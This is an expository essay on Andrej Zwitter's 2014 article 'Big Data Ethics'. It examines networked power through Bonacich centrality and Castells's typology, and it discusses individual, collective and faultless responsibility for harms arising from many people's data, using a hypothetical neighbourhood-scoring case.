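# Andrej Zwitter's "Big Data ethics" (2014): networks, power and moral responsibility

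## What did Zwitter argue in 2014?

"Big Data Ethics" is an article by Andrej Zwitter, a scholar of law and political theory, in the first volume (2014) of the journal *Big Data & Society*. At the time he held a chair in international law and politics at the University of Groningen, and he had a doctorate in legal philosophy and international law from Graz, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*. Zwitter argues that the mass collection of digital data challenges modern ethics' assumption that individuals act, can roughly foresee the consequences, and are responsible for what they do. SAGE officially launched the journal in London on 29 October 2014, where its editor, Evelyn Ruppert, described its main aim as providing a space for debate across disciplines about big data and society, as Big Data & Society (2014) reported on its blog. This account follows Zwitter's one-page version of the article,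 *Big Data Ethics* (2014), written for a website on database systems and dated 17 December.

Big data means very large and varied collections of digital data, together with the methods people use to find patterns in them. Engineers usually define it by the volume, speed and variety of the data. Zwitter and Hadfield (2014), in *Governing Big Data*, instead contrast it with traditional statistical datasets, which hold variables that a researcher chose. Big data accumulates both chosen and random information about individuals and groups, often over long periods. Datafication fills these collections by turning actions, people and things into digital data. Hasselbalch (2019), in *Making sense of data ethics*, takes the word from a 2013 book by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Kenneth Cukier, who wrote of an effort to "quantify the world". The older term "moral agency" means the capacity to act in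 ways for which others can hold one responsible.

### The debate in 2014

In April 2014, before "Big Data ethics" appeared, Zwitter and Amelia Hadfield, a lecturer in politics at Canterbury Christ Church University, published an editorial on big data in *Politics and Governance*, a journal they edited together. Edward Snowden had recently exposed the scale of American surveillance, and several governments were quarrelling with their allies over it. Zwitter and Hadfield argued that people generate the raw material of big data "largely involuntarily", by using phones and computers, and that companies and security agencies take much of it without their knowledge or consent. They thought that before the big data age, a decent ethics committee would probably have forbidden researchers to gather such information. They also saw big data as a large opportunity for political science and a new source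 of political, economic and even military power. They asked whether codes of conduct for corporations and codes of ethics for research would help. Three days later, Zwitter called for such a code outright in an opinion piece for his university.

Richards and King (2014), two American authors, also titled their paper *Big Data Ethics*, and readers easily confuse it with Zwitter's, published the same year. They wrote for a law review and began from privacy law. They argue that four values should govern flows of data: privacy, confidentiality, transparency and identity. They define privacy as the rules a society has for the use of personal information, so a fact shared with a doctor or a phone company can still deserve protection. They use "identity" to mean individuals' ability to define who they are, which they fear institutions will erode by predicting and sorting people "before we make up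 our own minds".

Richards and King argue that "privacy self-management", the legal scholar Daniel Solove's name for leaving each person to read notices and adjust settings, has failed. People could once roughly gauge how what they handed over would be used, but now they cannot, because the value of big data lies largely in later and unexpected uses. Zwitter starts from much the same observation. But while Richards and King mostly discuss what institutions do to people, Zwitter argues that people also affect each other without meaning to, and asks what this means for their responsibility.

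### The usual conditions of responsibility

Most philosophical accounts share three conditions for holding a person responsible, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012). The person must have helped cause the outcome, must have known or been able to consider what might follow from her action, and must have acted freely. Many philosophers think acting freely requires that she could have done otherwise, though philosophers disagree about this.

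The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) gives a simple case. John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. John caused the injury, but most people would hesitate to blame him if he thought the button was a light switch, had no idea that Mary was there, or had his hand forced onto the button. But if a sign above the button warned that it starts the treadmill and John never bothered to read it, his ignorance is his own fault, and most philosophers deny that it fully excuses him.

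### The argument in steps

Zwitter does not number his steps, and he moves quickly between claims of different kinds. In order, they are these:

1. Modern ethics assumes individual responsibility. Zwitter dates the assumption to the late eighteenth century and says that people have taken it for granted since. This is a conceptual claim with some intellectual history behind it.

2. People cannot foresee what their data will do. Big data and social media have outrun the average consumer's ability to judge the effects of his or her actions. Those whom Zwitter calls data generators, such as online shoppers and phone owners, often do not know which data companies collect or what anyone could use them for. This is an empirical claim.

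3. Power becomes networked. In a hyper-connected society, power comes to depend on connections between actors, and those who own data and can analyse them, chiefly companies and governments, gain over those who cannot. The claim is conceptual where it revises what "power" means and empirical where it identifies who has gained.

4. Knock-on effects grow. These are unintended consequences of an action that reach other people through a network. Zwitter holds that dense networks both increase such effects and make it more random whom they hit, and he speaks of "hyper-networked ethics" in a society where this happens. The claim is empirical.

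5. Ethics must therefore look beyond single decisions with knowable outcomes. It has to take in the actions of many people who are often unaware that they have set anything in motion, and it has to guide scientists, governments and companies in how they handle data. This is the normative conclusion.

In his conclusion, Zwitter defines individual agency as knowledge plus the ability to act, and he counts preserving it among the main challenges for governance. So he wants to extend ethics beyond individual choice while still protecting people's ability to choose.

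Zwitter's history of ethics is broad, and philosophers could dispute it, because ethics has usually focused on individuals but not exclusively. He is partly supported by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on computing, in which accounts of responsibility are usually about human agents whose actions have well-defined, direct consequences. But the same entry defines responsibility for "a person or a group of people". Philosophers were also writing about collective responsibility well before the internet. In *The Network Effect on Ethics in the Big Data Age*, Zwitter (2016) himself cites a 1948 article titled "Collective Responsibility".

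The claim about foresight matters much more to the argument. Zwitter writes that data generators are at an ethical disadvantage in knowledge and free will, which correspond to two of the three conditions in John's case. A shopper who does not know that a store keeps her purchase history, for example, cannot weigh what the store might do with it. The disadvantage in free will arises because people come to depend on services that run on big data. Zwitter thinks the "internet of things", the spread of connected devices through homes and cities, deepens that dependence and widens the gap between what one party knows and what the other can do.

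Whether such ignorance excuses a person depends on how much they have to foresee, and philosophers disagree about that, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on knowledge explains. Some require John to have believed that exactly this kind of harm, a broken arm, might follow, while others require only that he believed someone might get hurt. On the first view, a person who clicks "like" on a page is innocent of nearly everything that later happens with the click. On the second, anyone who knows that companies profile their users may already know enough to bear some responsibility. Zwitter does not choose between these views in his short version, and his claim is far stronger on the first.

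The online counterpart of the sign John didn't read is the privacy policy, which hardly anyone reads. Richards and King cite research suggesting that reading these policies and making the choices they offer would take a user hundreds of hours a year. It is hard to call people negligent for skipping that, so Zwitter's users have a better excuse than John does.

The excuse may not last, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a programmer who released an experimental "worm", a program that copies itself, onto the internet when such programs were still new. It multiplied much faster than he expected, and he lost control of it. His surprise would not excuse him today, because people now know what worms do. If people learn what can happen with personal data in the same way, Zwitter's point about foresight will be less true in later decades than it was in 2014.

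Zwitter makes two claims about knock-on effects, one about their quantity and one about their randomness. He gives examples of such effects but doesn't measure how many there are or how random they are. The two claims need not go together, because a network could spread more harm while the harm fell predictably on the same people each time. That would call for a different response than random harm would.

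To get from facts about foresight, networks and side effects to a new ethics, Zwitter needs another premise, roughly that a harm which keeps arising from many people's actions requires a response even if no single contributor deserves blame. Without it, someone could accept all those facts and still conclude that unforeseeable harms are nobody's fault, which is how ordinary morality treats most accidents. Zwitter came close to stating this premise in E-International Relations' *Interview* (2023), where he said that network effects mostly result from many individual actions, that this makes individual culpability very difficult to judge, and that society therefore has to take collective measures, such as regulating large companies.

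### The examples

Zwitter opens with Facebook parties and the Arab Spring as illustrations, without describing either. A Facebook party happens when an invitation meant for friends spreads across the site and strangers turn up in large numbers. The example suits the argument well because the host did something small and ordinary, and the neighbours had to live with the result.

The Arab Spring suits it less well. Protesters used Facebook and Twitter during the uprisings, and Egypt's government responded by cutting off internet and mobile communication, as Zwitter and Hadfield had noted in April. This is good evidence that messages sent through a network can have enormous effects. But many of the people who posted wanted such effects, unlike John with his light switch. Zwitter's phrase for what networks spread, "collateral damage", is an odd description of a revolt that its participants had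 chosen.

His other two examples concern data more directly. One is the sale of Facebook "likes" to marketing companies, which use them to target advertising at very small market segments. The other is sentiment analysis of Twitter, in which software estimates a population's mood from its posts. Zwitter thought people could use this to manipulate groups politically. He does not explain how one person's click could affect anybody else. Joe McNamee, then director of the campaign group European Digital Rights, later did so in an interview collected in Nguyen's *The ethics of big data, Facebook & Cambridge Analytica* (2018). He said that when a user gives Facebook five pieces of data, the company compares them with similar data from a billion other people and generates five new pieces about the user, which the user will never see. On this description, each user's clicks help to expose other users,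 and the user cannot tell which ones.

Nguyen was responding to a scandal similar to Zwitter's Twitter example. Facebook had admitted that it failed to keep the data of as many as 50 million users from reaching Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm. Zwitter, one of the experts she interviewed, said that the firm had gone beyond profiling to "big nudging", which can work on unconscious desires and so undermine a person's freedom of choice. Cambridge Analytica denied wrongdoing. Another interviewee, Jörg Pohle of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society, thought much of the outrage was due to Donald Trump, since almost everyone had applauded when Barack Obama's campaign used social media data to target voters. If Pohle is right, this sort of political targeting was already established when Zwitter warned about it, but the public did not yet object.

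### Why privacy is not the new problem

In the short version, Zwitter mentions privacy mainly to set it aside. He writes that the known difficulties with big data, including privacy, are "not per se new". He thinks people underestimate its effect on understanding. Someone who cannot grasp what her data could be used for cannot make an informed decision about giving them away, and secrecy rules do not fix that.

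Legal history mostly supports him. Richards and King trace the law of confidentiality back centuries, and they point to long-standing American rules on wiretapping, credit records and the unauthorised use of photographs. But they also describe a case that weakens his argument. In 1979 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Smith v. Maryland* that callers had no reasonable expectation of privacy in their phone records. That case concerned one person's calls on one line for a limited time. More than thirty years later, the government relied on the ruling to defend collecting the records of nearly every American's calls. In 2013 one federal judge, Richard Leon, found that circumstances had changed too much for the old decision to apply. Two weeks later another judge, William Pauley, found that it still did. If Leon was right, scale alone can turn an old privacy problem into a new one, and Zwitter's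 distinction between familiar privacy problems and new problems of agency is less clear than he suggests.

### What he expected to follow

In law and politics, Zwitter predicted that campaign observers, police, social services and lawyers would increasingly become "data forensic investigators". They would use big data in their own work and need the same skills to recognise when others exploited it illegally.

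Zwitter raised the problem of anonymous data for social scientists. A researcher can remove every name from a collection of posts and still learn a great deal about the groups whose members wrote them. By December he no longer considered anonymity enough, though that spring he and Hadfield had described ethically sound big data as data that people provided voluntarily and that researchers had anonymised.

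He also wanted children, adolescents and adults to learn about the unintended consequences of their digital footprints, which he considered a task beyond ordinary digital literacy. This proposal fits poorly with the rest of his argument. If teaching can show people what effects their data will have, then they fail to foresee those effects because they haven't been taught, and the old ethics of individual choice may apply again in many cases once they have been. If the effects are as random as he says, lessons can do little more than warn people that something may happen. There was little evidence on whether warnings change behaviour, and the experts whom Nguyen interviewed in 2018 interpreted it in opposite ways. McNamee believed that people had begun to change how they behaved online. Pohle said that very few had done so after Snowden's revelations, and he did not expect more to do so after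 Cambridge Analytica.

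## Does a person's position in a network determine their power?

Zwitter writes that in a hyper-connected era, power is "changing into a more networked fashion". This could mean that people have power because of their own connections or because they control the network that connects everyone else, and he doesn't separate the two meanings. For example, a popular teenager has many connections on Facebook, but the company decides what she can do with them.

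In his 2016 chapter on the network effect, Zwitter concludes that individualistic norms may have to change to match "a network logic of power and responsibility". He cites two sociologists whose work bears on the two meanings of power. Bonacich's *Power and Centrality* (1987) gives a formula for calculating people's standing from their ties. In *A Network Theory of Power* (2011), Castells asks who builds networks and sets their goals.

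### Degree and density

The simplest measure of someone's position is degree, the number of direct ties that person has. Density, which describes a whole network, is the number of ties that exist divided by the number that could exist. A network of five members can have at most ten ties, one for each pair.

A platform and four users who have no ties to each other form a "star" network. It has four of ten possible ties, so its density is 0.4. The platform has degree 4 and each user has degree 1, so the platform dominates. If five people all have ties to one another, the density is 1 and everyone has degree 4. Nobody dominates this network, although everyone in it has as many ties as the platform has in the star. A degree of 4 therefore means little unless we know the degrees of the others.

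Density alone does not show who dominates either. Five people in a chain, each linked only to the next, also have four ties and a density of 0.4, but none of them holds a position like the platform's. LibreTexts' *Introduction to Centrality and Power*, a chapter by Robert Hanneman and Mark Riddle, whose textbook Zwitter also cited in 2016, connects density with how much power people in a network can exert at all. To measure how evenly they share that power, the sociologist Linton Freeman compared the inequality of degrees in a network with that in a star of the same size, the most unequal network possible. The differences between each member's degree and the highest degree add up to 12 in the star of five and 2 in the chain, so the chain is about 17 per cent as centralised as the star.

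Hanneman and Riddle give three reasons why the center of a star network is an advantageous position. If one user refuses to deal with the platform, it still has three others, but a user who breaks with the platform has no one else to deal with. The platform can also reach every user directly. Because users can reach each other only through the platform, it can charge them for the service or cut one of them off.

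### Bonacich's formula

Counting ties treats every tie as equally valuable. Hanneman and Riddle imagine two men, Bill and Fred, in LibreTexts' *Degree Centrality*. Each has five close friends, but Fred's friends know many other people and Bill's know hardly anyone else. Fred can spread news further, but Bill's friends depend on him more. Bonacich's formula allows for both effects:

c(α, β) = α(I − βR)⁻¹R1

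R is a table, or matrix, with a row and a column for each person. It contains a 1 where two people have a tie and a 0 everywhere else. The bold 1 at the end of the formula is a column of ones, and multiplying R by it gives a list of everyone's degrees. I is the identity matrix, which leaves any list of numbers it multiplies unchanged. The exponent −1 means the inverse of a matrix. Each person's score depends on the scores of others, and taking the inverse solves the equations for all the scores at once. The result, c, is the list of scores, and α only sets their scale. β sets how strongly, and in which direction, the scores of a person's partners affect that person's own score.

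Under this rule, a person's score is the sum, over all their partners, of α plus β times the partner's score. In the chain A–B–C–D–E, with α = 1, B's partners are A and C, so B's score is 2 + β × (A's score + C's score). Because the chain is symmetrical, A and E have equal scores, as do B and D.

| β | A and E | B and D | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| +0.2 | 1.59 | 2.95 | 3.18 |
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
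| −0.2 | 0.68 | 1.59 | 1.36 |

At β = 0 the scores are the degrees, so B and C are equal. C's partners, B and D, have four ties in total, while B's partners, A and C, have three. With β = +0.2, C gains 0.8 from its partners' ties and B gains 0.6. With β = −0.2 they lose those amounts, so B scores higher. Smaller corrections for more distant ties don't change the order. Bonacich keeps the size of β below a limit that depends on the network (the reciprocal of R's largest eigenvalue, about 0.58 for this chain), because beyond it the corrections no longer add up to a finite total. Published scores usually look different from these because Bonacich chose α so that 1 marks roughly the middle of the range. The *power centrality* function in the network software igraph follows the same convention.

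A positive β suits things that spread, such as information. If α = 1 and β is the probability that someone who receives a message passes it on to any given contact, a person's score is the expected number of messages they set off across the network. This is close to a measure of Zwitter's knock-on effects. C sends two messages, and the expected total is 3.18, counting those two and any that come back.

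A negative β suits bargaining in which a deal with one partner rules out a deal with another. In such bargaining, it is an advantage to have partners with few alternatives. B can drive a hard bargain with A, because A can deal only with B. But C has to deal with B or D, both of whom can turn to someone else.

Bonacich wrote the formula to explain experiments and simulations that the sociologist Karen Cook and her colleagues had published in 1983. In one experiment, people in positions like those in the chain bargained over how to split 24 points, and each could make only one deal per round. The person in B's position kept an average of 15.43 points when dealing with someone at the end and 13.97 when dealing with the person in the middle, who therefore kept only about 10. Conventional measures of centrality, which rank actors by the importance of their positions in a network, had put the middle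 person first. In simulations of three larger networks, the people next to the ends again did best. But for one of those networks, the formula gave the wrong order at every value of β until Bonacich altered R to ignore some ties in one direction, a fix he called ad hoc.

So the person whose messages travel furthest can be in a weaker bargaining position than her neighbours. This matters for Zwitter because he discusses power and knock-on effects together. It also matters for the individual agency he wants to preserve, whose two parts, knowledge and the ability to act, correspond roughly to the two signs of β. Contact with well-informed people can increase someone's knowledge, while having other partners to turn to increases her ability to act. A user who learns exactly what a platform does with her data gains knowledge but no greater ability to act.

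### What the ties leave out

Researchers have to choose the sign of β, because a map of the ties does not determine it. In Bonacich and Rodan's *Comment & Response on Choosing the 'β' Parameter*, Bonacich insists that the choice depends on the kind of relationship. For example, American college football teams compete, but they rise in the rankings by playing highly ranked opponents, so β should be positive. Simon Rodan, a management scholar, agrees that the choice should be based on theory, but warns that in some networks both signs give nearly the same scores. A researcher who wrongly assumes that powerful partners are harmful may then find statistical support for that assumption, even though the same data would have supported the opposite one.

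Sharing data differs from the bargaining in Cook's experiment because a shopper who gives one company her address can still give it to ten others. But her time is limited, and she may have only one practical way to reach her friends. The right sign for β therefore depends on whether one is studying how information about her spreads or how easily she can refuse a platform's terms. In the star network, the platform ranks above its users with either sign. Its score is 2.7 times a user's at β = +0.2 and 16 times a user's at β = −0.2. These ratios depend on the chosen β, so they are not estimates of how much more powerful a real platform is.

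A more serious problem for Zwitter is that Bonacich measures only the importance that comes from ties. His formula leaves out differences in rights and duties, the quality of information and the value of what people offer. He warns that the scores can be very misleading unless members are equal in these respects, which platforms and their users plainly aren't. When Zwitter writes that ownership of big data mostly benefits companies and governments with the "knowhow and equipment" to analyse it, he is describing resources rather than connections. Two companies with the same customers could have very different power if only one could analyse the data it collected.

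Centrality has also been a misleading guide to power among real companies. Bonacich cites his research with William Roy on American railroads between 1886 and 1905, in which they traced the directors that companies shared. The railroads in the middle of the whole network were not especially important, because they sat between separate business communities and were marginal to all of them. Power lay with the companies at the centres of those communities.

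A network's connections can show who can reach whom, who depends on an intermediary and who has alternatives. To judge a person's power, one also has to know what passes through those connections and what each party owns or is allowed to do.

### The power to build the network

Bonacich takes R as given. Castells is more interested in who decides what R contains. He distinguishes four forms of power, with confusingly similar names:

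- Networking power is the power that people and organisations inside important networks have over those outside. Gatekeepers exercise it when they let someone in or keep someone out.
- Network power comes from the standards that members have to follow. Anyone who wants to take part must accept them, and as more people adopt a standard, its alternatives may disappear.
- Networked power is the power that some members have over others within a network, such as an editor's power over what a newspaper publishes.
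- Network-making power is the power to build a network and "program" it, which means setting its goals, or to connect different networks so that they cooperate. Castells calls those who do these things "programmers" and "switchers".

He considers network-making power the most important of the four. In the star, for example, adding the six missing ties between members would create the fully linked network. The platform would keep its four ties but lose its advantage, because users would no longer need it to reach each other. Whoever can prevent those six ties from forming therefore has more power than a count of existing ties would suggest. Hasselbalch gives a real example of such design choices. Facebook built the interfaces that gave outside developers its data so that those developers could track users and share data about them in bulk. This made possible the data collection that Cambridge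 Analytica later used.

Castells calls the bargain that companies offer internet users the "commodification of freedom". People get access to global communication and, in exchange, give up privacy and become targets for advertising. But companies can't control everything users do with that access. A digital message can spread beyond anyone's control, even the sender's, as happened to the hosts of the Facebook parties Zwitter describes. Users can also organise against those in power. Castells thinks resistance works through the same mechanisms as domination, by changing a network's goals or breaking its links to other networks. Limits on campaign donations, for instance, weaken the link between business and politics.

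Castells wants observation to be able to refute his theory. But he proposes that those who hold power are always networks of actors, and one can describe almost any company, ministry or family that way, so it is hard to imagine what evidence would refute this part of the theory. Bonacich's formula doesn't have this weakness, because it makes predictions that can be wrong, and they were wrong for one simulated network.

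### Distributed or concentrated?

Zwitter and Hazenberg (2020), in *Decentralized Network Governance*, apply Castells's four forms of power to digital technology. They argue that power has become fluid, that an individual, a company or a state can hold it depending on the relationship, and that it "becomes a function of centrality". This last claim is too strong, given the chain experiment. They also present networked power as Castells's dominant form and count connecting networks as part of it, whereas Castells assigns that role to network-making power and ranks that form highest. The difference matters because members throughout a network can have some power over each other, but far fewer can set up a network or change its purpose.

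Zwitter and Hazenberg's main example is The DAO, a fund whose rules ran as computer code on Ethereum, a blockchain (a record of transactions copied across many computers). In June 2016 someone exploited the code and drained millions of dollars' worth of tokens. Ethereum's core developers wanted to return the money by changing a record that was supposed to be permanent. Most of the "miners", who ran the computers that maintained the record, followed them, but a minority refused and carried on with the old version, so Ethereum split in two. Ethereum was designed to have no centre, and everyone technically had an independent vote, but Zwitter and Hazenberg conclude that prestige and networking power can still decide such votes. They also observe that large server farms and pools of miners were making blockchains more centralised. Unlike a typical Facebook user, though, the dissenters could leave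 and take a working copy of the network with them.

Hasselbalch focuses much more directly on the imbalance. She proposes a "data ethics of power", a framework for revealing the power relations in a big data society and finding ways to shift them in people's favour. She locates power mainly in the asymmetry between citizens and the institutions, both companies and the state, that collect and process their data. She quotes Paul Nemitz, a European Commission official, who said in 2017 that the ethical challenge lay chiefly with data controllers, the organisations that decide how to use personal data, because "they have power over people". Zwitter starts instead from the ordinary user who cannot foresee the effects her data will have.

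Hasselbalch drew on nine interviews and on her own work in European policy circles, where she sat on official expert groups and had founded an organisation in the field. This is good evidence of how policymakers understood power over data, but it can't show how much of that power anyone had. The research on media ownership that Castells refers to is more useful here. It found that a small number of conglomerates and their partners held network-making power, although they depended on investors and on each other. Castells rejects the idea of a single power elite.

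Power over data is better described as concentrated, although no single party holds all of it. The activity that produces the data is distributed, and so is the harm that can follow from it, which makes blame difficult to assign. Companies depend on their users as a group, and a mass departure would hurt them badly. But in a star network with a platform at the centre and four users around it, a user who leaves loses their only tie, while the platform keeps three of its four. Losing one user would hardly affect a platform with a billion. Castells described the same pattern in HIIG's interview *Making sense of our connected world*, saying that new technology let networks grow in a way that centralised decisions while decentralising the work of carrying them out.

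## Who is responsible when harm comes from many people's data?

Zwitter compares big data with global warming. Many people and companies produce the emissions that warm the planet, and he writes that countless individual actions and measurements similarly produce a digital image of the world. The comparison is useful because philosophers have argued for decades about whether a person does wrong by adding a tiny amount to a large harm. But unlike warming, which is itself harmful, a collection of data harms nobody until someone uses it.

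Suppose 10,000 people in a city let apps on their phones record where they go. One of them, Ana, has a weather app that does this. A data broker, a company that trades in personal data, buys the records and combines them into a score for each neighbourhood, based on when and where its residents travel. A lender buys the scores and stops offering loans in Ana's neighbourhood, Eastfield. Ana's own record shows only trips to work and to her sister's house, but she can no longer borrow from the lender. Neither can her neighbours, including those who don't own a phone.

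### Does one person's contribution matter?

One common test of whether a person caused a harm is too strict. It counts her as a cause only if her action was both necessary and sufficient for the harm. An essay on the American Philosophical Association's blog, *Climate Change and Individual Responsibility* (2016), applies this test to a flood thirty-five years in the future that climate change has made worse. No one person's emissions are necessary for the flood, because it would have happened without them. Ana's record isn't necessary either, since the broker could have calculated the same score from the other 9,999. But by the same test, the broker didn't cause the exclusion either, because its score wasn't sufficient without the lender acting on it.

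The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made this argument about emissions famous. *It's Not My Fault* (2005) surveys the moral principles that might oblige individuals to reduce their emissions and finds none that he can defend. He denies that driving a gas-guzzling SUV for fun is immoral, though he allows that it may be morally better not to, and that people who do such things regularly should perhaps feel guilty. If he is right, Ana has little to worry about. *Don't Join the Joyride*, a reply to this line of argument, contends that people may have duties even when each contribution is tiny, and that they do have them in some cases where a harm emerges only from many actions together. A neighbourhood score emerges in this way, because no single record contains it.

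In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls ignoring tiny effects a mistake in "moral mathematics". He imagines a thousand thirsty, wounded men in a desert and a thousand people who can each pour a pint of water into a cart. The men will share the water equally, so each pint gives each man a thousandth of a pint more. Once a hundred people have poured, nobody can notice the effect of one more pint. If unnoticeable effects never mattered, the other nine hundred would have no reason to pour, although together they could raise each man's share from a tenth of a pint to a full pint.

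Parfit concludes that benefits and harms can be imperceptible. If thirst couldn't become less painful by an amount too small to notice, no pint after the first hundred would relieve anybody, and a full pint would be no better than a tenth of one, which he finds absurd. In his harmful version of the case, which the writer Julian Sanchez summarises, a thousand torturers each turn a dial that slightly increases the current in a thousand victims' machines. No victim can feel the effect of any one dial, but Parfit thinks these torturers act as wrongly as if each had tortured one person.

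Unlike Ana, the torturers know what their dials do. Parfit's principle for the desert case also applies only to people who know the facts and believe that enough others will contribute. He shows that "my share is too small to matter" is a poor excuse, but he doesn't address the excuse "I didn't know."

Ana's record may also make no difference, because the lender either excludes Eastfield or doesn't. For such cases Parfit multiplies the size of the effect by its probability. On one estimate he cites, a voter in a large, closely contested American state had about a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election, when the country had two hundred million people. The expected benefit of voting would therefore outweigh the burden on the voter if the better candidate benefited Americans, on average, by more than half that burden. If Ana's record had a one in 10,000 chance of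 tipping the lender's decision, and the decision cost each of 10,000 residents $200, then sharing it would do $200 of expected harm, which is a lot of harm to do for a weather forecast. But the figures in Ana's case are invented, and she could not find out the real ones.

### Who could have prevented the harm?

The main weakness of Zwitter's comparison with car emissions is that a company controls how location records are combined, whereas nobody owns the mixture of carbon dioxide from different cars or decides how it mixes. The company can delete a file or refuse to sell it, although it loses much of that control once a buyer has a copy.

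According to Parfit, the people who together cause a harm are the smallest group who would have prevented it if they had all acted differently. Requiring the smallest group excludes bystanders who had nothing to do with the harm. Suppose the broker needs records from 6,000 phones to produce a reliable score. At least 4,001 of the 10,000 owners would have had to withhold theirs to prevent the exclusion, but the broker or the lender could have prevented it alone. These two tie as the smallest group, and Parfit admits that ties require a further rule, but Ana is in neither group.

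But if a second broker had been ready to sell the same scores, only the lender could have prevented the exclusion by acting alone, and neither broker would be responsible under the rule. That seems too generous to companies that may have known what they were selling, so we also have to ask what each party knew and how freely it acted.

Ana knows that her app uses her location, but she doesn't know that the score or the lender exists. The broker knows which records it combined and who bought the score. The lender knows it refuses people because of where they live, even if it doesn't know how the broker calculated the score.

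Ana can turn off location tracking and give up her local forecast, but she can't opt out of the score, because her neighbours' records would still describe Eastfield. The broker and the lender can both act differently. Competitors may put pressure on them, but the prospect of lower profits doesn't force them to continue.

People are normally to blame for their ignorance if they had reason to find out and could have done so with reasonable effort, as John could have by reading the sign above his button. If the broker never asked what the lender wanted the scores for, its ignorance is culpable. It could have asked before signing the contract, and it had reason to, since lenders buy data to decide whom to lend to. Ana would have had to trace her record through companies she had never heard of. The less people like her can find out, the more they depend on the broker to ask, and the stronger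 its duty to do so. The ignorance that Zwitter describes can therefore excuse Ana and strengthen the case for blaming the broker.

### Can a group be to blame?

In *Collective Responsibility*, which Zwitter cites, Lewis (1948) argues that only individuals can be guilty. He describes a burglary involving two thieves, an acquaintance who gave them information, someone who covered their escape and a dealer who disposed of the goods. Lewis holds that each is guilty of his own part, so there are several crimes rather than one crime with shared guilt. In the Eastfield case, the analyst who designed the score, the manager who sold it and the executive who used it would each be responsible for their own decisions. Ana would not be responsible for anything, because Lewis does not blame people for ignorance they could not avoid.

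Lewis wrote soon after the Second World War, and one of his concerns was the guilt of ordinary Germans. He warns against judging people's wickedness by the size of a social evil, because individuals can usually change such evils only by acting together. This is close to Zwitter's point about unintended effects, but Lewis sees no need to give up individual responsibility. He accepts that a court may treat a company as a single person for practical purposes, just as a teacher may punish a whole class when he can't identify the culprits, but he denies that this makes every pupil guilty.

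Lewis thinks people are guilty only of conduct they themselves considered wrong. The trouble is that this would excuse a broker's staff who had never thought about the residents of Eastfield. Cooper, in *Collective Responsibility* (1968), suggests a stricter standard. A driver with poor skills and bad nerves may be unable to avoid a crash, but Cooper would still blame him if most drivers could have avoided it. By that standard, the broker is to blame if most brokers would have seen the danger, although everyone is excused if the whole industry is careless.

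Cooper's main claim is that a group can be to blame when none of its members is. He imagines a tennis club that closes even though its members paid their subscriptions and its committee tried hard. The club lacked team spirit, which no member could have supplied alone. He compares such a group to a stew, which can be delicious even if none of its ingredients is. Downie (1969), in *Collective Responsibility*, replied that a group's responsibility can't always be broken down into that of its members, but that what remains isn't moral responsibility. Cooper (1969), in *Collective Responsibility—Again*, said that Downie had misunderstood one of his points. Cooper accepted that being responsible involves deserving blame, and had denied only that it depends on whether blame would do any good.

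Phone owners are a much looser group than a tennis club, with no committee and no way to make decisions together. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility*, sceptics doubt that any group can form intentions or deserve blame, and these doubts are hardest to answer for a crowd like this one. A company is a better candidate for blame because it has procedures for making and changing decisions. Zwitter cites two articles by Toni Erskine on the same issue for states. In the first (2001), she discusses assigning responsibilities to "institutional moral agents", and in the second (2010), she warns of harming innocent individuals while punishing "delinquent" states. Punishing a company carries a similar risk, since a large fine could lead it to lay off an analyst who had objected to the scores.

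Inside the company, investigators may face the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of assigning responsibility when many people contributed to an outcome. One engineer cleaned the location records, another drew the neighbourhood boundaries and a salesman signed the contract. Software did part of the work, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that complex technology can make it even harder to identify who or what is responsible. Better records would help when one person did wrong and nobody can find out who, but not when everyone behaved acceptably and the harm came from the combination of their actions.

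### Responsibility without fault

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher of information, developed a theory for harms that have no culprit. In *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, Floridi (2012) argued that actions too small to matter morally can add up to something that does. His detailed examples, though, were of good results. In one, Britain's Co-operative Bank gave the charity Oxfam 25p for every £100 that customers spent on an Oxfam-linked credit card. Together with other payments under the scheme, this raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007.

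Floridi (2016), in *Faultless responsibility*, asks who should answer when the result is bad. He thinks traditional ethics struggles with this because it concentrates on intentions, and intentions don't add up as effects do. If Alice means to do one thing and Bob another, and their actions together cause a third, it doesn't follow that they meant to cause the third. His method therefore leaves intentions out:

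1. Identify the harmful outcome.
2. Identify everyone whose actions helped to cause it.
3. Hold each of them fully responsible by default.
4. Change their behaviour through laws, incentives or social pressure, and repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

The third step is modeled on the training of neural networks, in which a program traces an error back through the network and adjusts the connections that produced it. People can escape responsibility by showing they weren't involved, and Floridi allows for degrees of responsibility.

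Floridi illustrates this with two rulings by the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch law let two cyclists ride side by side. When a third joined them, the court held all three fully responsible in a 1948 ruling, because each could easily have put things right. The law also let three boats moor side by side on a certain river. When a fourth joined them, the court held only its owner responsible in a 1931 ruling, because the other three boats could not easily have moved. Ana is like the owners of those three boats, since she could do little to change the score. The broker and the lender are more like the cyclists. So although Floridi leaves out intentions, responsibility in his examples still depends on what each person could have done.

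Floridi's theory is also less necessary in Eastfield than it first appears. He designed it for actions that are harmless in themselves, such as Ana's use of her app. Refusing loans to a whole neighbourhood is harmful in itself, and Floridi accepts that people remain individually responsible for conduct that is already wrong.

One objection is that holding people responsible when they have done nothing wrong is unfair, and that responsibility without fault has little to do with blame. Floridi replies that some responsibility is tragic, because people can be responsible for things they could not have prevented. In other cases, he says, everyone should know the rule in advance, and its purpose is to prevent harm rather than to blame or punish. But earlier in the same article he calls the people his method identifies "blameable/praisable", so he does not separate the two ideas consistently. Knowing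 the rule also helps cyclists far more than phone owners, because a cyclist can see a third rider approaching, while Ana cannot see what the broker will do with her record.

Floridi's reply is more convincing for companies. Under strict liability, the legal model for his theory, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for the damage it causes even if nobody was negligent. The operator can take precautions and insure itself, which its customers cannot do for it. A similar rule for data brokers would give them a reason to check their buyers, and residents could receive compensation without proving intent. It would be clearer to call this liability and keep "blame" for people who were at fault.

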